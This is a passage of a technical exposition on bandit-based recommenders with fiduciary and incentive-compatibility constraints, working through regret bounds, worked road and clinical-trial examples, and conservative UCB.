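If neither condition holds, some option could beat R₁ but looks worse than R₁. Until something has beaten the default, the recommender can offer this option only alongside better-looking ones, and there is always some chance that those are all tried first and none beats the default. So the constraint causes no long-run loss exactly when one of the two conditions holds for every value the default might take.

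On the three roads, the first condition holds for 18 of the 31 possible values of the default's saving. It holds at 5 minutes or less, because both other roads then look at least as good as the default; at exactly 10, because the second road just reaches the floor and the third cannot beat it; and at 20 or more, because neither other road can beat the default. For the other 13 values, the floor causes some loss.

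If every reward, including the default's, is either 0 or 1, the floor causes no long-run loss, because the recommender may try any option when the default gives 0, and no option is better when it gives 1. A service that records only whether a recommendation worked, and whose options either always work or never do, could therefore adopt EAIR without permanent loss. Such loss can arise when the default is decent but not the best possible.

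### The worst cases

Bahar and colleagues study how large the ratio between neighboring standards can get, and for each pair they construct an example in which the stricter one does badly.

To compare the informed policy with EAIR, they let the default always give 1. Each of the other K − 1 options gives H with a probability just under 1/H, and 0 otherwise. The prior mean of each of these is just under 1, so no portfolio containing any of them reaches the floor, and everyone gets 1 for ever. The informed policy gets H unless all the other options fail. As their prior means approach 1, the ratio approaches

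H · (1 − (1 − 1/H)^K) ≥ H · (1 − e^(−K/H))

When K = H = 10, the probability that all nine other options fail is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. The informed policy therefore averages 0.613 × 10 + 0.387 × 1 ≈ 6.5, about six and a half times as much as any EAIR recommender. With more options, the ratio rises toward 10.

The floor forbids trials here that would sacrifice almost nothing in expectation. If each untried option has a prior mean of 0.99, nine people would each lose 0.01 in expectation, and everyone after them would gain about 5.5. A recommender allowed to fall short of the default by 1% could try every option. The large ratio is therefore at least as strong an argument for loosening the floor slightly as for having no floor.

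Comparing EAIR with EPIR requires an example with an option that beats the default and whose advantage can offset worse options in a lottery. Let H = 10 and K = 12. The default gives 10 with a probability just over 1/9, and 1 otherwise. The second option always gives 2. The other ten each give 10 with a probability just under 1/10, and 0 otherwise.

If the default gives 10, everyone takes it under either standard. If it gives 1, an EPIR recommender may use the second option but none of the last ten, whose prior means are just below 1. Everyone gets 2. An EAIR recommender can mix the second option with each of the ten in turn until someone has tried them all, after which people get 0.651 × 10 + 0.349 × 2 ≈ 7.21 on average. The long-run averages are

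EPIR: 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 2 ≈ 2.89

EAIR: 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 7.21 ≈ 7.52

The ratio is about 2.60. The printed proof leaves out the factor 8/9, the probability that the default is low, in the EAIR average, which would make the ratio 2.88. The slip matters because the paper states a general lower bound of

(H + 2)/3 · (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H))

The bound is 2.53 for 12 options, so the corrected example still exceeds it. But with H = 10 and 14 or more options, the example falls below the bound, and the printed proof no longer works.

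The bound is true, because a different example gives a much larger ratio. Suppose the second option gives 2 with a small probability and 1 otherwise, while the default gives 10 just often enough to keep the highest prior mean, and 1 otherwise. The other ten options are as before, except that their prior means are much closer to 1 than the second option's. An EPIR recommender then averages barely more than 1. An EAIR recommender can pair the second option with each of the ten, and because their means are so close to 1, each of them gets nearly all the probability in its pair. The recommender will almost certainly try all ten before it tries the second option. As the small probabilities shrink, the ratio approaches 10 × (1 − 0.9¹¹), or about 6.9.

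This example also shows that the first worst case is fragile. In that case, everyone gets 1 under EAIR. This example differs mainly by adding one option that looks very slightly better than the default, and an EAIR recommender then does almost as well as an informed policy.

To compare EPIR with the delegate, Bahar and colleagues use a default that gives 0 or 2 with almost equal probability, a second option that always gives 1, and K − 2 long shots like those above. If the default gives 2, neither recommender tries anything else. If it gives 0, the delegate takes the certain 1 and stays there, because the long shots have prior means just below 1. The EPIR recommender only has to match the default's 0, so it can try all the long shots. With H = 10 and K = 12, the delegate averages 1.5 and the EPIR recommender 4.43, about 2.95 times as much. The general lower bound on this ratio is H/3 · (1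 − e^(−(K−2)/H)).

All three ratios share a weakness: they depend on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every reward in the first example doesn't change which portfolios meet the floor, and everyone still loses about 5.5 compared with an informed policy. But the ratio falls from 6.5 to about 1.05. Zero has a natural meaning for money, but for minutes saved it depends on which route the service measures from. In the 2025 model, where the default is worth zero, a recommender that always suggests the default has no finite ratio. Regret doesn't depend on where the scale starts, though it does depend on the units.

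### When all the options look alike

The ratio is much smaller under less contrived priors. Bahar and colleagues consider options that are each equally likely to give any whole number from 0 to H, except that one has a tiny extra chance of giving H, which makes it the default. They prove that the informed policy then does at most 8/7 times as well as the best EAIR recommender.

Every other option has a prior mean of H/2. If the default gives more than that, which happens about half the time, the recommender cannot explore, and people get 3H/4 on average. If the default gives less, the recommender can try everything. With a great many options, the best of them is close to H, so the EAIR average is close to

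1/2 × 3H/4 + 1/2 × H = 7H/8

The informed policy gets nearly H, so the ratio of its payoff to 7H/8 is about 8/7. Knowing every option is less of an advantage when there are fewer options. If H is large, the ratio is about 1.03 for two options, 1.05 for three and 1.10 for ten.

The worst case is so much worse because the recommender stops exploring when the default is worth far less. With uniform priors, it stops only when the default is worth more than half of the highest possible reward, whereas in the worst case with H = 10, it stops when the default is worth a tenth of that reward.

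Regret still grows forever in the uniform case. With many options and H = 30, the loss from EAIR approaches 30/8, or 3.75 minutes per person. For a city with a million drivers, that adds up to 3.75 million minutes every time they all make the trip, a loss that is easy to underestimate from the ratio of 8/7 alone.

### Regret when rewards are noisy

With noisy rewards, regret keeps growing even without a floor, though much more slowly than the number of people.

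Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows this with an algorithm called Successive Elimination. The algorithm tries all the options in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each average. It drops an option once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an option's mean is Δ below the best. The algorithm needs on the order of log T / Δ² trials to rule that option out, and each trial loses Δ, so the option adds about

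Δ × log T / Δ² = log T / Δ

to regret. For a fixed set of options, regret is therefore at most of order log T, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm that does well on every problem can improve on that rate. When the number of people grows from a thousand to a million, log T only doubles.

The constant 1/Δ can be very large when two options are nearly equal, but choosing the worse one then loses little. Balancing these two effects gives a regret bound of order √(KT log T) that holds for any means. More refined algorithms remove the logarithm, and the textbook proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem.

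*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a problem that forces this much regret. All options succeed half the time except one, whose success rate is higher by √(K/T). With ten options (K) and a million people (T), the better option succeeds 50.3% of the time. Detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 100,000 trials per option, or a million in total, so the better option becomes clear only at about the time the last person is reached. Each wrong choice loses an average of 0.003 successes, or about 3,000 over the million people.

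The table compares how regret grows.

| Setting | Growth of regret with the number of people T |
|---|---|
| Static rewards, no floor | Stops at KH or less |
| Noisy rewards, no floor, fixed means | Order log T |
| Noisy rewards, no floor, worst case | Order √(KT) |
| Static rewards, EAIR floor | Can be proportional to T |

The EAIR recommender has the easiest learning problem in the table, but its regret grows fastest because the floor can rule out trying an option even once. Noise slows a bandit algorithm's learning, but the algorithm can always take another sample.

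### Why sublinear regret protects no individual

Sublinear regret guarantees very little for any particular person. A good bandit algorithm could be changed to deliberately give the worst option to the 10th, 100th and 1,000th users, and so on for every power of ten. This would harm six of the first million people and add at most 6 to total regret if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over T users, the added regret is of order log T, so the modified algorithm keeps the same growth rate as the original, even though it still gives some people the worst option long after it has learned which option is best.

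There is no reason for real algorithms to do that, but they do concentrate their losses on early users. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* defines *instantaneous regret* as the loss in a single round. For Successive Elimination, it gives a bound of roughly √(K/t), times logarithmic factors, for the person who arrives in round t. With ten options, this limits the hundred-thousandth person's expected loss to about 0.01 before the logarithmic factors. For the first ten people, the bound is at least 1, which is the most anyone can lose, so it guarantees them nothing.

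Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the same objection to average regret. In a clinical trial, average welfare can be high even if doctors test drugs carelessly on the first patients. Judging the algorithm only by its last round ignores those patients. They propose replacing the average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the T expected rewards and takes the T-th root. They call the difference between the best option's expected reward and this geometric mean *Nash regret*.

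A geometric mean falls sharply if anyone's expected reward is close to zero. UCB1, for example, starts by trying each option once. If it does so in a fixed order and one option has a mean of zero, the person given that option has an expected reward of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. Barman and colleagues show that standard UCB has no meaningful guarantee on Nash regret. Their algorithm, Nash Confidence Bound, begins by choosing options uniformly at random, so each early person expects at least 1/K of the best mean. It then switches to a modified form of UCB. A refined version keeps Nash regret to the order of √(K log T / T), almost the best rate possible even for ordinary average regret.

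This is a guarantee to individuals of a sort, and like EAIR it applies before the draw, but it isn't measured against what a person would have got alone. In the basic algorithm, with ten options and a million people, the random phase covers about 124,000 of them. If nine of the options are worthless, each of these people gets on average a tenth of what the best option gives. A patient whose usual treatment was the best option would be far better off staying with it.

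*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further and takes the geometric mean over the options that people receive in a single run, before averaging over runs. Ghosh argues that this suits clinical trials, which happen only once. Under this measure, a person's chance of getting a better option no longer offsets a bad draw in that run's score. If anyone receives an option with a mean of zero, the whole run scores zero, even if everyone else gets the best option. Ghosh therefore has to assume that every mean is above some positive minimum.

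With that assumption, a single bad outcome again counts for very little. Suppose the best mean is 1 and one person in a million gets an option with a mean of 0.01. The geometric mean falls by about 4.6 millionths and the ordinary average by about one millionth. That person's loss counts between four and five times as much under the new measure, but in a large population it is still negligible. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) places both measures in a family of averages with a parameter p, where p = 1 gives ordinary regret and p = 0 gives Nash regret. Lower values of p put more weight on the people who do worst. All of these measures still combine everyone's rewards into one number, while EAIR sets a separate condition for each person.

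The last table compares the recommenders. The first five rows give results for the three roads, in minutes averaged over the priors, with the delegate choosing an untried road when there is a tie. The delegate, EPIR and EAIR differ by only about 0.03 minutes per driver, because most of their loss comes from cases in which none of them can explore.

| Recommender | Everyone expects at least the default? | Total loss to the informed policy | Long-run ratio |
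|---|---|---|---|
| Default every time | Yes | Grows by 2.53 per driver | 1.169 |
| Delegate | Yes | Grows by 0.29 per driver | 1.017 |
| Best EPIR recommender | Yes | Grows by 0.28 per driver | 1.016 |
| Fiduciary Explore and Exploit | Yes | Grows by 0.26 per driver | 1.015 |
| Full exploration | No | Stops at about 22.6 | 1 |
| Successive Elimination, noisy rewards | No | Order log T for fixed means, at most √(KT log T) | 1 |
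| Nash Confidence Bound (refined), noisy rewards | No | At most order √(KT log T) | 1 |

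## When principals can refuse the recommendation

When the default saves 8 minutes, the best EAIR portfolio gives the second driver a 40% chance of a recommendation for the third road. A driver who can refuse will not follow that recommendation. She knows that she is second and that the first driver took the default, so nobody has tried either of the other roads, and their expected savings are still 10 and 5 minutes. If the app suggests the third road, she will take the second instead. She then tries the second road with no chance of trying the third, which the lottery was meant to avoid.

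### Advice worth following

Under an incentive compatible (IC) recommender, a principal does best by following the advice, given what she knows. For every option r that the recommender may suggest, this requires

E[Xᵣ | the recommender suggests r] ≥ E[Xᵢ | the recommender suggests r], for every option i

EAIR instead conditions on the history h, which the principal never sees. Bahar and colleagues (2025) call the two conditions orthogonal, meaning that either can hold without the other. The 60/40 lottery meets EAIR, but the second driver would refuse one of its two possible recommendations.

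The opposite can happen with just the first two roads, under a scheme like that of Kremer and colleagues. The first driver takes the default. The second driver hears "second road" if the default saved 19 minutes or less, and "default" otherwise. When she hears "second road", she can infer only that the default saved between 0 and 19 minutes, or 9.5 on average. The second road saves 10 on average, so she follows the advice. The recommender then knows both roads, except when the second could not have beaten the default, and every later driver does as well as under an informed policy.

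But the recommender knows exactly how many minutes the default saved. If it saved 19, the recommender is sending her down a road that it expects to be 9 minutes worse. In 9 of the 20 cases in which she hears "second road", the default saved between 11 and 19 minutes, and she loses 5 minutes on average by obeying. EAIR forbids the recommendation in all nine cases. These cases also cause nearly all of an EAIR recommender's long-run loss on the three roads, so the IC recommender removes that loss at the expense of one driver.

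Averaged over everything the first driver might have found, she still expects to save 15.3 minutes by following the app, compared with 15 if she ignored it. Under any IC recommender, a principal expects to do at least as well as the default, because she could always take the default instead. EAIR implies the same average guarantee.

### Thresholds that rise

One driver is enough on these two roads because the second road looks fairly good. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example with a less attractive alternative. Option one's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while option two gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The recommender suggests option two to the second person whenever option one gave less than 0.1, and with probability p when it gave more. On average, following this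 advice gains her 0.005 from the low rewards and loses her 0.405 × p from the high ones. She follows it only if p is at most 0.005/0.405, or 1/81.

Kremer and colleagues show that a threshold rule does better than the random rule. A person sent to option two gives up less when option one gave 0.15 than when it gave 0.9, so the recommender should start with the cases where option one gave the least. Here it can suggest option two to the second person whenever option one gave 0.2 or less. Option two is then tried in 20% of cases, compared with 11% under the random rule.

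The third person has another reason to trust a recommendation for option two, because someone may already have tried it and received 1. The threshold can therefore rise to about 0.31 for the third person and 0.41 for the fourth, and by the thirteenth it covers every possible reward. Only one person explores in each run. If option one gave 0.99 and enough people are still to come, the twelfth person explores and gets an option worth 0.1 on average, though the advice is still worth following given what that person knows.

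### Hiding one explorer in a block

Thresholds are hard to extend to many options or noisy rewards. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) uses a simpler method. The method divides people into blocks, and in each block one person at a random position explores. The others are recommended whatever looks best, and nobody can tell which kind of recommendation they have received.

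Suppose that, on the first two roads, the explorer always gets the second road. The other people in the block get it only if the default saved less than 10 minutes. With four people in a block, the average advantage of obeying a recommendation for the second road, weighted by how often each kind of recommendation occurs, is

3/4 × 55/31 − 1/4 × 5 ≈ 0.08 minutes

The 55/31 is the second road's total advantage in the cases where it looks better, divided by the 31 possible savings from the default. The 5 is its average disadvantage when the recommender sends someone there regardless of what the default saves. With three people in a block, the result would be about −0.48, so drivers would refuse the recommendation.

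*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the general condition that the chance of exploring must be small compared with how much better the alternative is likely to look once the data are in. The option recommended to an explorer must also depend on no more information than the recommendations to others do.

The device works with almost any bandit algorithm, which chooses the explorers' options. According to Slivkins, this multiplies regret by factors that depend on the priors but not on the number of people. Mansour and colleagues prove a similar result for settings where users differ or the recommender sees only part of the outcome. None of this limits how bad an explorer's option can be, and the recommender may consider it far worse than the default.

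### The fiduciary version

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues keep the blocks but let Fiduciary Explore and Exploit choose for the explorer. The steps are as follows.

1. The first person gets the default, which reveals R₁.
2. If R₁ is below the lowest prior mean, μ_K, the next K − 1 people get what a delegate would recommend. Otherwise they get the default.
3. Everyone after that belongs to a block of B people. One person at a random position in each block gets the next recommendation from Fiduciary Explore and Exploit.
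4. The others in the block get a delegate's recommendation if some option has beaten the default, and the default if none has.
5. Once Fiduciary Explore and Exploit has finished exploring, everyone gets the best option found.

EAIR holds throughout, because every recommendation comes from Fiduciary Explore and Exploit, from a delegate, or is the default itself.

The second step makes the first block possible. Without it, a driver in that block who heard "third road" would know that she was the explorer. Because of the second step, the recommendation could instead mean that the default and the second road both did so badly that an earlier driver tried the third and found it best.

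The block length B must give that second explanation enough weight. Bahar and colleagues choose two positive numbers, ξ and γ, such that for every option i, the probability that all the other options' rewards are more than ξ below μᵢ is greater than γ. Suppose a person gets a recommendation for option i and considers taking option j instead.

- With probability 1/B she is the explorer, and obeying could lose her at most H, the highest possible reward.
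- With probability (B − 1)/B she is not. The recommendation then comes from a delegate, so obeying cannot lose anything in expectation, and with probability γ it gains her at least ξ.

Obeying is worthwhile if

−H/B + ξγ(B − 1)/B ≥ 0

Multiplying by B gives ξγ(B − 1) ≥ H, so B must be at least H/(ξγ) + 1. Rounding up to a whole number of people gives

B = ⌈H/(ξγ)⌉ + 1

For H = 10, ξ = 1 and γ = 0.05, this is 10/0.05 + 1 = 201 people, each with about a 0.5% chance of being the explorer.

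The printed proof needs two small repairs. It presents the left side as an expectation given the recommendation, but uses probabilities from before she hears it. We can fix this by reading each term as including the probability of getting that recommendation. The proof also assumes that whenever all the other options fall short of μᵢ, somebody has tried option i by the end of the second step. This also requires R₁ < μ_K, so the definition of γ should include that condition.

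In the 2025 version, Bahar and colleagues wrap their faster algorithm in the same way and use the same formula for B. But rewards in that version range from −H to H, so a single bad recommendation can lose 2H. The argument above would require ⌈2H/(ξγ)⌉ + 1 people, or 401 in the example.

Like the bounds on exploration time, the formula is very conservative. For the three roads, it gives blocks of 612 drivers even with the best choice of ξ and γ. Working through the cases shows that blocks of four are enough, provided the recommender tries the second road before the third whenever the plan permits either order. Each block contains only one explorer, so a lottery that needs four explorers on average to produce a trial takes about 2,400 drivers with blocks of 612 and 16 with blocks of four.

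Blocks are necessary only because people know their place in line. If everyone considers every place equally likely, Bahar and colleagues show that the unmodified Fiduciary Explore and Exploit is IC, as long as enough people arrive. Each option is explored at most once, but nearly everyone gets it if it turns out best, so a recommended option is far more likely to have been found best than to be on trial. By their formula, about 93 million drivers are enough for the three roads.

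### People who wait on the default

In the scheme of Mansour and colleagues, everyone except the explorer gets the apparent best option, whereas in the fiduciary scheme they sometimes get the default even when something else looks better. Suppose the default saves 8 minutes and nobody has tried the other roads. A delegate would send the next driver down the second road. If the other drivers in the block got the same advice, one of them would try the second road before the recommender could pair it, still untried, with the third. The recommender therefore gives them the default, which saves 8 minutes each, until an explorer has found something better or no further exploration is possible.

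This meets EAIR, since the waiting drivers get exactly the default, but it serves them poorly. With blocks of 612, an average of about 500 drivers would wait on the default, while a delegate would soon have given everyone trips averaging about 11.7 minutes. The long-run gain from waiting is only 0.05 minutes per driver, so about 37,000 people would have to use the service before the total time saved made up for the time lost by waiting. With blocks of four, a few hundred would be enough.

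In the EPIR version, Bahar and colleagues use the same block length but give everyone except the explorer a delegate's recommendation from the start. An EPIR recommender never needs a good option to offset a poor one, so using up a good option does no harm. Explorers are also better protected because they get the stricter guarantee. This looks like the better scheme for the three roads, where EAIR adds so little to long-run welfare.

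### What persuasion cannot reach

Some options will never be tried under any incentive-compatible (IC) recommender. Kremer and colleagues show that if the first option can never give less than the second option's prior mean, everyone takes the first whatever the recommender says. Suppose the default road always saves between 10 and 20 minutes, while another road saves 90 minutes with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The second driver knows that the default saves at least 10 minutes and the other road 9 on average, so she stays on the default. The third driver knows that the second reasoned this way, so she stays too, as does every later driver. If all savings between 10 and 20 minutes are equally likely, a fully informed policy would save 22.5 minutes on average, but the drivers save 15.

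Bahar and colleagues therefore assume that every option has some chance of giving less than the prior mean of any option ranked below it, and drop the options that nobody could be persuaded to try. A planner can also pay people to explore. Kremer and colleagues argue that a planner with a budget should spend all of it on persuading the second person and leave the scheme unchanged for everyone else.

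A default of known value causes a different problem. In the 2025 paper's example, everybody knows that the default is worth exactly 0, and the other four options have prior means of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The first person takes option one. Suppose it gives less than 0. The second person knows that nobody has tried anything else, so if she hears any recommendation other than option one, she takes option two, which has the highest remaining expected reward, 1. If that option also gives less than 0, the recommender can never get anyone to try options three and four.

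The recommender would sometimes have to suggest option one again to keep option two in reserve, even after seeing that option one is worse than the default. Bahar and colleagues call a recommender that does this *harmful*. They show that when every good option turns out worse than the known default, a recommender that satisfies both IC and EAIR cannot explore the poor options without being harmful. EAIR permits this advice because a portfolio can offset option one's known loss with option two's expected gain. A person who drew option one would certainly do worse than with the default, and nobody would learn anything from it.

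Bahar and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model so that the default's reward is uncertain and its prior mean is the highest, as in the 2019 paper. The first person then takes the default, and a later recommendation to take it again doesn't reveal how well it did.

### Patients who can stay out of a trial

A patient in a blinded medical trial does not know which treatment she is getting, so she cannot swap it, but she can decline to join. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, therefore compare joining only with her outside option, normally the treatment that looks best before the trial. They lower this benchmark if that treatment is unavailable elsewhere or if patients value contributing to science.

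A trial is meant to measure every treatment accurately, so it would ideally assign treatments evenly. Li and Slivkins instead favor the treatment that does best in a warm-up stage. In the main stage, each patient gets a random treatment with probability ε and the favored one otherwise.

Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients, so staying out of the trial is worth 0.5, and patients think a new treatment is equally likely to cure 20% or 60%. Giving everyone the better treatment would cure 55% on average, while assigning treatments at random would cure 45%. If the better treatment were known, a trial could therefore assign at random up to half the time without making patients expect to do worse than by staying out. Li and Slivkins use half of that limit, so the probability of random assignment, ε, is 0.25 and joining is worth about 0.525, provided the warm-up identifies the better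 treatment. Their bound on the mean squared error is then four times the bound for an even split, so the trial needs four times as many patients in the main stage for the same guarantee. They also prove that no design in a broad class can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The paper's formula for the warm-up requires about 74,000 patients on each treatment in this example, although a few dozen would probably be enough. The trial could pay volunteers for this stage, but its estimates of the treatments' effects exclude their data.

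Now suppose the warm-up shows that the new treatment cures only 20% of patients. One patient in eight still gets it, so a patient who joins has a 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.46 chance of being cured, which is lower than if they stayed out. Patients still join because they do not know this, but an EAIR trial could not continue on these terms. Li and Slivkins note that only a trial that always assigns the patient's outside option could meet a guarantee covering every possible pattern of outcomes.

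### Persuasion without a shared prior

All these schemes need the recommender and the principals to share priors. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* instead requires the algorithm to have low *swap regret*. To calculate swap regret, we group the rounds by which option the algorithm suggested. For each group, we find the most that the principals could have gained in total by all switching to one other option, and then we add up these gains across the groups.

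Suppose 1,000 people are recommended the second road, which is 1 minute faster than the default for 990 of them and 5 minutes slower for the other 10. If they all switched to the default, they would lose an average of 0.94 minutes each. A person who is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 therefore does best to follow the recommendation, whatever she believes about the roads, but a person who knows she is among the 10 does better to refuse it.

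The result therefore depends on people being unsure of their place in line. Someone may know that she is roughly the 113,000th user, but her uncertainty must span more than about the square root of the total number of users. She must also believe that every option has a reasonable chance of being best and that rewards change slowly. Under these conditions, following the advice is approximately the best choice if everyone else follows it too. As Kremer and colleagues point out for a similar model, people then have a reason to spend effort finding out their place.

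*Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (ICML 2026) studies users who arrive with different characteristics, as patients do. The algorithm first explores within the incentive constraint and then concentrates on the most uncertain options. A larger "persuasion budget" speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. According to the paper's summary, the algorithm learns "without misleading users", but an incentive constraint alone cannot guarantee that. It ensures that the advice is good given what the user knows, but so was the advice given to the second driver who lost 9 minutes.

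The table sets out what each scheme offers a single person.

| Scheme | Given what she knows | Given what the recommender knows |
|---|---|---|
| Rising thresholds | Obeying is best | No guarantee |
| Hidden exploration | Obeying is best | No guarantee for the explorer |
| Fiduciary blocks, EAIR | Obeying is best | Her portfolio is at least as good as the default |
| Fiduciary blocks, EPIR | Obeying is best | Any option she may get is at least as good as the default |
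| Trial with a participation constraint | Joining is at least as good as staying out | No guarantee |
| Low swap regret | Obeying is nearly best if she is unsure of her place | No guarantee |

### Principals with information of their own

A service that wants to avoid persuasion cannot rely on returning users to do all the exploring, although they have reason to do some. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study users who each make a short series of decisions, such as people who repeatedly consult an AI system or shop at the same marketplace. These users explore within their own series, but too little for the group, and regret typically grows in proportion to time.

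Persuasion is harder when the recommender cannot see what people have learned. Chakarov and colleagues consider drivers who may have heard a traffic report. In their main example, option one's reward is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and option two gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each person privately sees the whole history with probability 1/2. If option one gave 0.7, anyone who has seen this will refuse to try option two. The recommender cannot tell who has seen it, so option one is the only advice everyone would accept, and nobody ever tries option two. The average loss compared with an informed policy is 0.072 per person.

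With two options, an EAIR recommender may also try the second only when the first gave 0.4 or less, so it would accept the same loss even if nobody could see the history. Private information thus gives these people some of the protection that a fiduciary rule would otherwise provide. A person who sees everything will refuse any option except the one that appears best, so only a delegate can be sure that she will obey.

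Chakarov and colleagues try to avoid the refusals by letting the recommender send messages other than a suggested option. They assume only that people avoid *dominated* options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation the person considers possible and better in at least one. In their main example, suitable messages make regret grow sublinearly, but in other examples no messages can. The approach also covers people who have several possible priors and cannot say which is right. Its requirement on the advice is weaker than IC, and it doesn't guarantee the individual a minimum payoff.

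Refusal can also make people better off. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a clinician who can see which of two treatments will work for a patient, while the recommender cannot. Each treatment works for half of the patients, so a recommender that could impose a treatment would choose correctly half the time. If the recommender leaves the choice to the clinician, every patient gets the right treatment.

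## When outcomes are noisy: a floor on the running total or on each round

When rewards are noisy, one trial is no longer enough to learn an option's value, so the recommender has to advise people about options whose value is still uncertain after someone has tried them.

Suppose doctors know that a standard treatment works for 50% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%. The new treatment's expected success rate is then also 50%, so an EAIR recommender can give it to the first patient. If it fails, its expected success rate drops to 1/3. With no third treatment to offset the shortfall, the recommender cannot try the new treatment again, although it still has a 25% chance of being the better one.

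More generally, the recommender may continue only while the new treatment has succeeded at least as often as it has failed. If a treatment works for 60% of patients, its failures will outnumber its successes at some point with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and the recommender must then abandon it permanently. Averaged over all success rates above 50%, the recommender abandons a better treatment 39% of the time.

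### Two ways to state the promise

The recommender in this example keeps its promise in *posterior expectation*. It averages over the treatment's possible success rates, given the prior and the results so far. After one success the average is 2/3, so the next patient may have the new treatment, even though there is a 25% chance that it is worse than the standard one.

The alternative is a promise that holds *with high probability*. The recommender computes a confidence interval for each option's mean and relies only on the lower end. This needs no prior and works whatever the true means are. The promise fails with some small probability δ, which is the chance of failure over the whole run, not the share of people who get bad advice. If δ = 1%, the recommender keeps its promise to everyone in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it may break it for many people at once.

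Without a prior, any untried option could be worthless, so most work on this problem lets the learner fall short of the default by a fraction α. The main choice is whether to apply this allowance to the running total or to each round.

### Saving up for a trial

In the model of Wu and colleagues, there are K alternatives and a default with mean reward μ₀, which the learner knows at first. Write m(s) for the mean reward of the option it chooses in round s. The constraint is

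m(1) + m(2) + … + m(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t

The left side minus the right side is the *budget*, which must never be negative. If α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. A default round earns 0.5 and so adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of a worthless option earns nothing and reduces the budget by 0.45, so offsetting it takes nine default rounds, or 99 if α = 0.01.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps in each round.

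1. It computes a confidence interval for each alternative's mean from the results so far.
2. It proposes the option with the highest upper end, as UCB1 does.
3. It computes the lowest plausible budget if it plays that option. Default rounds count as μ₀, and every other round, including the proposed one, counts as the lower end of that option's interval, or zero if the lower end is negative.
4. If this budget is at least zero, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the default.

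The third step recalculates the value of past rounds each time, so when an option keeps doing well, its earlier trials also count for more. Suppose there is one alternative, its observed average stays at 0.6, and δ is 1/10,000. With the tighter of the paper's two confidence intervals, the lower end stays at zero for the first 43 trials, each of which needs nine default rounds. After that, each trial needs fewer and fewer default rounds. The algorithm plays the default about 530 times in all, and after about 180 trials it uses only the better option. Each default round loses 0.1 compared with the better option, or about 53 in total.

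Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which plays the default until its total reward is far enough above the floor to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB could incur, and then runs UCB without further checks. Conservative UCB doesn't need to build up that margin in advance because it plays the default only when the next trial might break the floor.

### What the floor adds to regret

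Over T rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows about as fast as log T or more slowly. The first term is the usual rate without a floor, and the second comes from the default rounds. An alternative whose mean is Δ below the best needs on the order of L/Δ² trials before UCB drops it. Each trial may fall short of the floor by up to about Δ, so the total shortfall is of order L/Δ. Each default round makes up αμ₀ of that, so the algorithm needs about L/(Δαμ₀) of them, and each loses Δ₀, the gap between the default and the best option. If the alternative is worse than the default, Δ is at least Δ₀, so the loss is at most of order L/(αμ₀). The proof reaches the same order for alternatives that are better than the default, and there are K alternatives.

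BudgetFirst instead multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. With ten alternatives and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200 and K/(αμ₀) is 200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is therefore about 3,400 for Conservative UCB and 63,000 for BudgetFirst.

The constants in the bound matter for shorter runs. The paper's simulations use a default with mean 0.5 and alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the detailed bound on regret is more than 5,000 for the default rounds alone, even with the tighter interval. Total regret can't exceed 2,000 under any algorithm, because the worst option's mean is only 0.2 below the best. The simulations are better evidence for runs of this length. In them, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually comes close to that of ordinary UCB.

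Wu and colleagues also prove that some extra loss is unavoidable. If T is large enough and an algorithm meets the floor in expectation whatever the alternatives' means are, then for some means its regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 · αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2

For ten alternatives, a million rounds, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, these are about 4 and 441, so the floor adds nothing to the lower bound. With α = 0.001, the first rises to 388. A floor therefore has little effect on long-run regret if it allows a 10% loss, but it can have a large effect if it allows only 0.1%.

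The lower bound applies even if the floor must hold only in the last round, so checking only at the end does not improve the worst-case rate. It helps in practice, though, because the learner can explore early and catch up later. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm with only this final guarantee, has very low regret in the simulations but falls below the floor in the early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports the same early violations for ordinary UCB and tests a compromise that checks the floor only at set points and allows violations in between.

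If the learner doesn't know μ₀, it can estimate the default's mean as it does the others, and the regret bound keeps the same order. To make the floor hold in expectation instead of with high probability, it can set δ = 1/T and use a slightly smaller α. If an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, the extra term in the bound for Wu and colleagues' algorithm grows to the order of K/(αμ₀)², again ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

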